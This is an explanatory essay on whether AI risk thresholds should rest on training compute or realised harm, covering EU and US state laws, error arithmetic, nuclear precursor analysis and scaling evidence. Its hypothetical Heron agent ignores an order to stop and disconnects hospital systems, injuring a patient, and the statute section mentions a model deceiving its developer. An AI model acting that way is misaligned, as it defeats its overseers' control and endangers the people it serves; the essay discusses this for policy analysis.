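# Whether AI risk thresholds should target training compute or realised harm

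## What a risk threshold is and where it can be set

In AI governance, a risk threshold is a point at which a company or model becomes subject to scrutiny, a warning or a stop. The models are general-purpose ones, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts, in a process called training, until the model can turn a request into useful text, code or action. A lawmaker can base the threshold on size, so that anyone who trains a large enough model owes the government a notice or a safety plan before the model has harmed anyone. This leaves time to act, but it relies on a guess about what a large model will do. A lawmaker can also base the threshold on injury, so that duties begin when people are hurt. That approach relies on facts, but it can only help prevent later injuries. The European Union and three US states have written thresholds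 into law, and all four use both kinds.

### A quantity, a value and a consequence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The rule compares a quantity with a set value, and anyone who exceeds that value faces more regulatory scrutiny. People can therefore disagree about what to measure, where to set the value, and what should happen when someone exceeds it.

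For example, a US bank with $250 billion or more in total consolidated assets counts as "systemically important" under the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely. The quantity is assets, the value is $250 billion, and the consequence is closer supervision. Regulators use assets as a proxy for the damage that a bank's failure would do, because assets are easier to measure. The danger presumably doesn't jump when a bank reaches $250 billion. Bommasani and colleagues count this among the persistent defects of thresholds: most risks rise smoothly while a threshold applies at a single point, and a threshold has to use something measurable even when the risk itself is not.

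For AI, the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second. Current law uses two values, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second without a break, would perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^26 in a little under four months.

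### From the training budget to the injury

Between a training run and an injured person there are several other places to put a line. An imagined model, Heron, can show them.

In January, Heron's developer sets aside chips and money for a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold applies to this figure, which the developer knows before Heron exists. The planned run exceeds both compute thresholds in current law.

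By June the training is over, and the company's testers give Heron a set of programs with security flaws. Heron finds most of the flaws and writes working attacks on them. Nobody could have worked out this capability from the January budget. A capability threshold is a set level of performance on tests like this one.

The company releases Heron in July. By October, 12,000 businesses have registered to use it. Many use it as an agent that operates computers for them and takes actions without a person approving each step. An exposure threshold would apply at this point. This kind of threshold is set on how widely a model is used, measured by users, business customers, downloads, or revenue as a proxy. An annex to the EU's AI Act includes such a number, 10,000 registered business users, among the criteria regulators can use to judge a model's reach.

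In November, a Heron agent that maintains a hospital's network keeps working after it is ordered to stop and begins to disconnect machines. An engineer cuts its access in time. Nobody is hurt, but somebody easily could have been, so the event is a near miss. The following February, the same thing happens at another hospital at night, when no engineer is at hand. The pharmacy system goes down and a patient receives the wrong dose. This is realised harm. A harm threshold is set at a level of such damage, which can mean deaths, injuries, losses or confirmed incidents.

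The injury came thirteen months after the budget. At each step in between, the evidence about Heron improved and the developer had fewer options left. Bommasani and colleagues call the moment at which a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". They conclude that a developer who learns early that a rule will apply has time to prepare, and that a rule cannot sensibly require anything that belongs to a stage before its trigger. For example, if a law required careful handling of training data only from developers whose models later proved popular, the duty would begin after the data had already been used for training.

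These measures also differ in how easily they can be checked. Outsiders can repeat a capability test, and the operator of a data centre can in principle check a claim about compute. Exposure can be hard even for the developer to measure. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download (an "open" release) may have no record of who uses the model or for what.

Heron's path is also simpler than most. The chain lists places where someone could look, and a given harm need not pass through all of them. A model of modest size and ordinary abilities can do damage because thousands of employers use it to sort job applications, and a compute threshold and a capability threshold could both miss it. A powerful model can do damage before it is released, while running inside its developer's own systems.

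Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four families, three of which lie on the chain. Cost-level thresholds include training compute. Model-level thresholds concern properties such as test results, and are comparable to the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which laboratories check directly. Impact-level thresholds concern use and its effects, as in the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fourth family concerns the developer, for example its headcount or revenue. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic thresholds of this kind, which measure a company's size but provide little information about any particular model, because a small firm can build an influential model. They give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

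### Covering, warning and forbidding

What happens when a threshold is crossed matters as much as where on the chain it sits. Thresholds serve at least three purposes, and people arguing about them misunderstand each other when one has the first purpose in mind and another has the third.

A threshold can decide who is covered by a law. The bank line does this, and so does the US rule that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping duties. A threshold can also raise a warning. US Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023 and no longer in force, worked partly in this way. It required companies to notify the government before they began developing a model that would take more than 10^26 operations to train. Finally, a threshold can forbid. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that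 in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable".

Laws can use the same threshold for different purposes. The executive order used 10^26 to trigger a notice, while the state statutes now use it to determine who they cover. Neither those statutes nor the EU's Act bans a model for exceeding a compute threshold. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest, barring the largest developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee.

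How much error is acceptable in a threshold depends on its purpose. If a law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer spends some staff time and some money on lawyers. Mistakenly banning the model does more harm, because the developer loses the product and everyone else loses the use of it. A crude proxy may therefore be good enough for deciding which models a law covers and quite unfit for deciding which models it bans.

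### Compute, capability and estimated risk

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, take a similar position. They distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures and give each its own task.

Compute thresholds apply first. They call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", but a developer can measure it easily and forecast it early. They would use it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security, but not to decide whether a developer may go ahead.

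Capability thresholds track risk more closely, since what a model can do is a large part of what makes it risky. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, and testing the model doesn't reveal any of these. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless make capability the main trigger for safety measures, up to and including a pause, because testers can evaluate it with more confidence than they can estimate risk. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy with capability thresholds.

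Their remaining category is the risk threshold in a narrow sense, which is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. People also use "risk threshold" for any of the lines discussed here, so the narrow kind is better called a limit on estimated risk. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

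Such limits apply directly to what people fear, while compute and capability thresholds rely on proxies for it. They also put different dangers into the same units, so that a company does not unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from another. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But these limits depend on risk estimates, and nobody can yet reliably estimate how much a given model changes the odds of a biological attack. A company whose launch depends on a low estimate also has a reason to produce one.

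Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map the ways a model could lead to harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is the main basis for day-to-day decisions. The risk threshold helps to set the capability threshold but does not dictate it.

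A limit on estimated risk differs from a harm threshold because analysts estimate risk before an event, whereas investigators count harm after it. The two are easy to confuse because both concern deaths and dollars. All three of Koessler and colleagues' categories of threshold can operate before anyone is hurt, so their scheme does not include a threshold for realised harm. They do suggest, however, that data on near misses and small-scale harm can help analysts set the other thresholds.

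### The laws in December 2026

The table lists the five rules that matter most. Only two of them are in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the executive order is no longer in force but still matters, mainly as the source of a compute threshold. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, traces Illinois's compute threshold to the order.

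| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | Further line | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP: presumption of "high impact capabilities" | The Commission can designate other models for their capabilities or impact | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million: heavier duties | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
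| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent (engrossed bill) |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded | More than 10^26 operations | None on revenue | None on harm; notice before development and results of safety tests |

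The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, but kept the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as shown in the consolidated text of 27 July reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the "systemic risk" class if it has high impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds that threshold. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also place a model in the class on other grounds, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The EU therefore treats compute as a proxy for capability and allows the resulting classification to be corrected in both directions.

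California chose a simpler definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The definition does not consider what the model can do, so a developer cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is harmless, and the state cannot add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. This makes the definition easier to apply, but its accuracy depends on how well training compute predicts how dangerous a model is.

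Capability thresholds apply at a later stage of the Californian law than the compute threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state sets the compute threshold but leaves the capability thresholds to each company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition gives figures for severity but not for likelihood, and Koessler and colleagues would want both in a limit on estimated risk.

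The revenue threshold has a more political history. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the increase to $500 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. New York first defined large developers by compute, then adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. California's stated aim is to reach "well-resourced" developers. Firms below the revenue threshold but above the compute threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents.

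Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its higher tiers would depend on revenue and AI spending. *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, defines a "large" developer as one that has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

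Every law in the table that is in force or soon will be combines an early threshold with a late one. The early threshold is based on compute and determines which developers and models the law covers. The late one is based mostly on harm and determines what a developer has to report. In the three states, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which counts even if nobody is hurt.

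Heron was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so all of these laws cover its developer. On an ordinary reading, the February injury would be a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and the developer would have to report it to California within 15 days of discovering it. None of the three states would require a report of the November near miss, because the agent disobeyed an order but deceived nobody. If the developer had trained Heron with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and everything else had happened the same way, the patient would have received the same wrong dose, but none of the state laws would have required a report. SB 53 "encourages" reports about models below the compute threshold but does not require them. The laws apply the harm threshold only to models above the compute threshold, so it does not cover harm caused by models trained with less compute.

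### Four tests

Four tests make it possible to compare lines at such different points on the chain.

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a signal flags. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP has poor sensitivity if many dangerous models need less compute than that. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, and it is poor if most models above the threshold are harmless. Improving one tends to worsen the other. A legislature that lowers the threshold to 10^25 will flag at least as many dangerous models, but it will probably also flag more models that are harmless.

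Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. For Heron, the lead time was thirteen months from the training budget, eight months from the tests in June and about three months from the near miss. A threshold on the injury would have given the patient no lead time, though it might have given some to the next patient.

The remaining test is resistance to gaming, or how hard it is for a company to stay under a threshold without making anything safer. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether it applied to them, and a great many concluded that it did not.

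## Misses, false alarms and lead time

Suppose that developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year and that ten of them are dangerous, meaning each will do serious harm unless someone takes precautions. The regulator doesn't know which ten. It sets a threshold on training compute, and 30 models exceed it. Eight of those are dangerous and 22 are harmless. The other two dangerous models needed less compute, so nobody looks at them.

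These figures give the threshold's sensitivity and precision, and a third ratio, the false-alarm rate:

- Sensitivity = dangerous models flagged ÷ all dangerous models = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%
- Precision = dangerous models flagged ÷ all models flagged = 8 ÷ 30 = 27%
- False-alarm rate = harmless models flagged ÷ all harmless models = 22 ÷ 190 = 12%

People often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate. This threshold flags only 12% of harmless models (its false-alarm rate), but 73% of the models it flags are harmless (a precision of 27%). Its supporters and opponents can therefore both cite accurate figures.

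Now the regulator lowers the threshold to one-tenth of its old value, and 80 models exceed it.

| | High threshold | One-tenth as high |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 30 | 80 |
| Dangerous models flagged | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harmless models flagged | 22 of 190 | 70 of 190 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% |
| Precision | 27% | 12.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 12% | 37% |

The lower threshold catches both harmful models that the higher threshold missed. To catch them, the regulator has to flag 50 more models, 48 of which are harmless, so there are 24 more false alarms for each additional harmful model caught.

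Precision is poor in both columns mainly because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. It gets worse as danger gets rarer. If developers released 2,000 models and still only ten were dangerous, a high threshold with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would flag eight dangerous models and about 230 harmless ones. Its precision would be 3%. In general, if b is the share of all models that are dangerous, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

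precision = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, flagged harmless models make up most of the denominator unless f is tiny too. For 27% of flagged models to be harmful again among 2,000 models, the regulator would need a signal that flags only about 1% of the harmless ones. We would need data to know whether training compute could ever separate harmful from harmless models that well.

### Who pays for the errors

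Suppose that a flag requires the developer to complete a $1 million safety review. The lower threshold then costs an extra $50 million and catches two more dangerous models, so it pays for itself if each early catch avoids more than $25 million of harm on average. That is a low bar, equivalent to a 2.5% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, the level California uses to define a catastrophe. But if a flag instead keeps the model off the market, and a harmless model is worth $500 million to its developer and customers, the 48 extra false alarms cost $24 billion and each catch has to avoid an average of $12 billion of harm.

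The two kinds of error also affect different people. A false alarm mainly burdens the developer and its customers, though it also harms the public slightly by keeping a reviewer busy with a harmless model instead of a dangerous one. A miss mostly harms outsiders, like the patient in the Heron example. A developer usually knows when it has received a false alarm and can complain to a legislator. Legislators presumably hear less from the people a missed model will hurt next year, because those people don't yet know they will be hurt.

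In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) prefer false alarms to misses. They want governments and companies to prevent severe harms rather than respond to them afterwards, and they recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. The arithmetic clearly supports them when an alarm leads to a review, but whether it supports a ban depends on the stakes. A biological attack could do far more than $12 billion of damage, but a regulator who banned models on a signal with 12.5% precision would stop seven harmless models for every dangerous one.

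In practice, a regulator could fill in only part of the table. Its staff can calculate the precision by examining the 30 models above the high threshold and counting the dangerous ones. To calculate the sensitivity, they would also have to examine models below the threshold, which they would have no particular reason to do. If they tested a random tenth of those 170 models, they would find neither of the two dangerous ones about 81% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the threshold misses nothing.

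### Five quiet years

A harm threshold has the same problem, because having had no catastrophe so far is weak evidence that catastrophes are unlikely. If catastrophes occur independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* explains that drug-safety analysts use the same distribution, the Poisson, when they measure exposure in patient-years.

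If catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.05 per year, or one every 20 years on average, the chance of five years without one is e^(−0.25), about 78%. A world that dangerous would therefore usually look safe for five years. Someone who initially thought the rate was equally likely to be 0.05 or zero should, after five years without a catastrophe, still assign a 44% probability to the 0.05 rate.

Medical researchers use the "rule of three" when they have seen no cases of an event. If they give a drug to n patients and none has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n. Drug regulators expect companies to use the rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It also works for periods of time. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is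 e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when rt is about 3. Five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6 per year, or one every 20 months. Ruling out a rate of 0.05 per year would take 60 years without a catastrophe.

A drug company can shorten the wait by enrolling more patients. If 3,000 people take the drug without the side effect, the upper limit on its rate is already one in 1,000. With AI catastrophes, we have only one world to observe, and counting in smaller units doesn't help. If 40 models were in use throughout the five quiet years, that would make 200 model-years and an upper limit of 1.5% per model-year. Across all 40 models, the limit would still be 0.6 catastrophes per year.

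The calculation also makes a quiet record look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that the rate stays constant and that somebody would have noticed any incident. Developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a quiet record is mostly evidence about earlier models. On whether incidents would be noticed, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" reported for a treatment to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which no respondent in a city reports a burglary, which is much better evidence if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. Unlike a catastrophe, smaller AI incidents are easy to overlook, and if only one in ten were recorded, five years without a report would exclude only rates above 6 per year.

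An absence of recorded harm is stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If a harm happened twice a year on average, the chance of seeing none in five years would be about 1 in 22,000, so after five years without a case, a regulator with good records could stop worrying about a rate that high. A harm threshold can therefore work well for frequent, moderate injuries. For a rare disaster, a count of zero is only weak evidence that the technology is safe, because it could easily be due to luck.

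### Time to respond

A warning is useful only if there is time to do something about it:

usable warning = lead time − response time

Response time runs from the signal until people are better protected. If a developer takes 15 days to report an incident, as California allows, investigators take three months to understand it, and the regulator takes another 12 months to make a rule, the response time is 15.5 months.

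If the regulator still has to write the rule, the response takes 15.5 months, which is longer than any of Heron's lead times. Even the training budget, which gave 13 months of warning, comes 2.5 months too late. If the rule already exists and only the report and the investigation remain, the response takes 3.5 months. The budget then leaves 9.5 months of usable warning and the tests leave 4.5, but the near miss still comes two weeks too late.

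AI models also become more capable during the response. A common measure of this is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. If it doubles roughly every four months, it doubles almost four times in a 15.5-month response, growing about 15-fold. A rule prompted by an incident involving one-hour tasks would then take effect when models can do 15-hour tasks.

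The 15-fold estimate is quite uncertain. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days, which gives about a 5-fold increase over the same 15.5 months, while its doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which gives about a 40-fold increase. METR had also measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, which is more than 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time and nearly as large as all the growth expected during the response.

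Sources also disagree about the direction of the error. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks like METR's favour tidy tasks and overstate what AI can do in real work. He points to internal data from OpenAI, where the length of research task that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data this autumn and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the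 capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A regulator could reasonably plan for 15-fold growth, but this figure describes tasks that are easy to score, and task length is itself only a proxy for danger.

Growth of this kind can be used to estimate the size of the safety margin that Raman and colleagues recommend. If models become dangerous when they can do 150-hour tasks, a regulator who needs 15.5 months to respond has to act when they reach ten-hour tasks, while one who needs 3.5 months can wait until they reach about 80 hours. The slower regulator will therefore flag many more harmless models.

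### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator changes after harm occurs, and a leading indicator changes before it. Intensive-care units track both kinds. The number of adverse events, in which treatment has harmed a patient, is a lagging indicator, and the number of near misses is a leading one. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian hospitals, distinguishes between these two types of event.

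A count of near misses may not convert into a count of injuries at a fixed rate. Heinrich, an early writer on workplace safety, proposed that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for each major injury. People came to call this a law, but according to the guidelines it was only an estimate.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more careful and gives each near miss its own probability. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program starts from reports that plants must file whenever a safety function fails or a plant departs from its licensed design. The NRC keeps permanent inspectors at every plant, and *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance with the reporting rule as "virtually absolute". A contractor screens the reports, and for each remaining event analysts estimate how likely it was, given what had already gone wrong, that the other safeguards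 would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged.

For example, suppose, with invented figures, a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other generator fails once in 100 attempts, and operators then fail to restore power in time once in ten, the event scores 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose while it was out of order. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor at one in 1,000 or more.

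Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). The first screen removed 141 and left 24, of which nine proved to be precursors, a precision of 38%. An inspection found a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported. Reporting and screening together therefore caught 90% of the known precursors, but this figure excludes any that nobody found. The NRC believes its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are too low, because screeners then usually dropped failures of safety equipment that had a working backup, and some of those failures would exceed the threshold today.

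Hunter's figures also count against fixed ratios like Heinrich's. Plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple tally would have given each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72.

Near misses can provide information about risk that an absence of accidents cannot. Analysts used two years of data, covering 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981, to estimate that severe core damage would happen about 1.6 times in 10,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, it would take 18,750 reactor-years without an accident to show that the rate was no higher than that, or nearly two centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. The analysts' estimate is rough because, as Sattison says, the early risk models were less than adequate.

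A leading indicator can fail to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for acting on it, as happened before the Three Mile Island accident. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, which was ample time to respond, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. An expert committee had recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse accident precursors systematically, but it took a lagging indicator, the damaged reactor, to prompt the NRC to set up its programme in the summer of 1979. The programme's first major report was published in June 1982.

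Hindsight makes the 1977 warning look clearer than it was. Analysts later found 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979, and they scored the Davis-Besse valve at one in 1,000. An event at the Rancho Seco plant in March 1978 scored 300 times higher. If the programme had existed then, its staff might well have looked at Rancho Seco first. The scores rank near misses by how close each came to disaster, but they can't be used to predict which kind of failure will cause the next disaster.

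The programme remained slow. In 1984 it skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with newer ones, and it finished analysing the skipped events only in 1997. A recent case was faster, taking nearly eight months. A relief valve at the South Texas plant failed to open on 5 October 2024, and Hunter (2025), in *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function*, completed the analysis on 29 May 2025. That delay is tolerable for a reactor, because the valve changes little in that time, but the time horizon of AI models would quadruple in eight months if it doubled every four.

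An AI regulator that wanted to copy the programme would lack the information it needs, which is a harder problem than speed. The NRC's analysts know which pumps, valves and generators prevent a power cut from causing a core meltdown, and they have decades of records on how often each one fails. Nobody has comparable information for an AI agent that ignores an order to stop, so an investigator who records that near miss cannot yet calculate how close it came to a catastrophe.

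## Does training compute track capability and danger?

Regulators can measure the size of a training run even if they can't yet score a near miss. The argument for basing risk thresholds on training compute has four premises: models trained with more compute are more capable, more capable models are more dangerous, developers know the compute before they release a model, and outsiders can check it.

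Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend all four. They add that compute is easy to calculate and that a developer who cuts it to escape a rule will usually get a weaker model. Compute also rises with the cost of a training run, so a threshold keeps the burden off small firms. But they consider compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Like Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, they would use a compute threshold only as a first filter. They would also let developers drop precautions based on compute alone if these prove unnecessary.

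A first filter doesn't have to rank every model correctly. It only has to put the models worth examining above the line.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

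Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American states' threshold.

Someone who knows nothing about the model can make a similar estimate from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their rated speed, Llama's training would take about 500,000 chip-weeks, equivalent to 50,000 chips running for ten weeks.

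Parameter count is easier to find out than compute, but it is a worse proxy because it leaves out the amount of training data. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 3.24 trillion parameters that used an eighth of them at a time would need about as much compute as Llama to train on the same data, because only its 405 billion active parameters count towards compute. A parameter threshold would still treat it as eight times larger.

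The opposite error happens when a developer trains a small model on more text because small models are cheaper to run. A model with 81 billion parameters and 78 trillion training tokens would also take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It might be somewhat weaker than Llama, but a threshold of 100 billion parameters would miss it.

People also disagree about which training to count. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through problems. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the research linking compute to performance was about pretraining and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The highest figure they knew of was 14%. The EU and California count later training too.

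Heim and Koessler's own figures suggest a problem with leaving post-training improvements out of a compute threshold. They cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^26, with hardly any change in the training compute counted under the law.

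### More compute and more capability

The evidence that compute produces capability began with scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's errors fall as its developer trains it with more compute. The standard measure of error is loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. A typical scaling law for the average loss L at compute C is

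L = E + k × C^(−a)

where E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to data. If a were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor. The returns diminish, but they are predictable.

For several years developers followed this curve upwards. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each of OpenAI's main GPT models was about 100 times larger than the one before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the abilities that appeared as the company's pretraining loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test data, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, models developed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

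Pachocki's account supports the premise, but he says nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. This matters for setting a threshold because a developer may be able to predict a model's loss from its compute budget without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a bank.

The account also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point in a reply to him. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

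| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly identical loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but is less capable than o1 and o3. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap of the same kind, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

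Loss and compute are different quantities, so the table alone doesn't refute the premise. The later models had extra post-training, which also uses compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. It guesses that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems and gets rewarded for right answers. This training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest questions of a mathematics test rose from 50% to 95%. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. Epoch AI believes that spending the same compute on further pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

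Similarly, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

A law that adds up all training compute weights every operation equally, so o1 counts as slightly larger than GPT-4o. Epoch AI treats this as one of three problems with compute metrics and expected it to grow. Reasoning compute had been increasing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning compute that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in roughly four to seven months. Its growth must slow once it takes up most of a developer's chips, but by then Heim and Koessler could no longer ignore it on the grounds that it adds about 1%.

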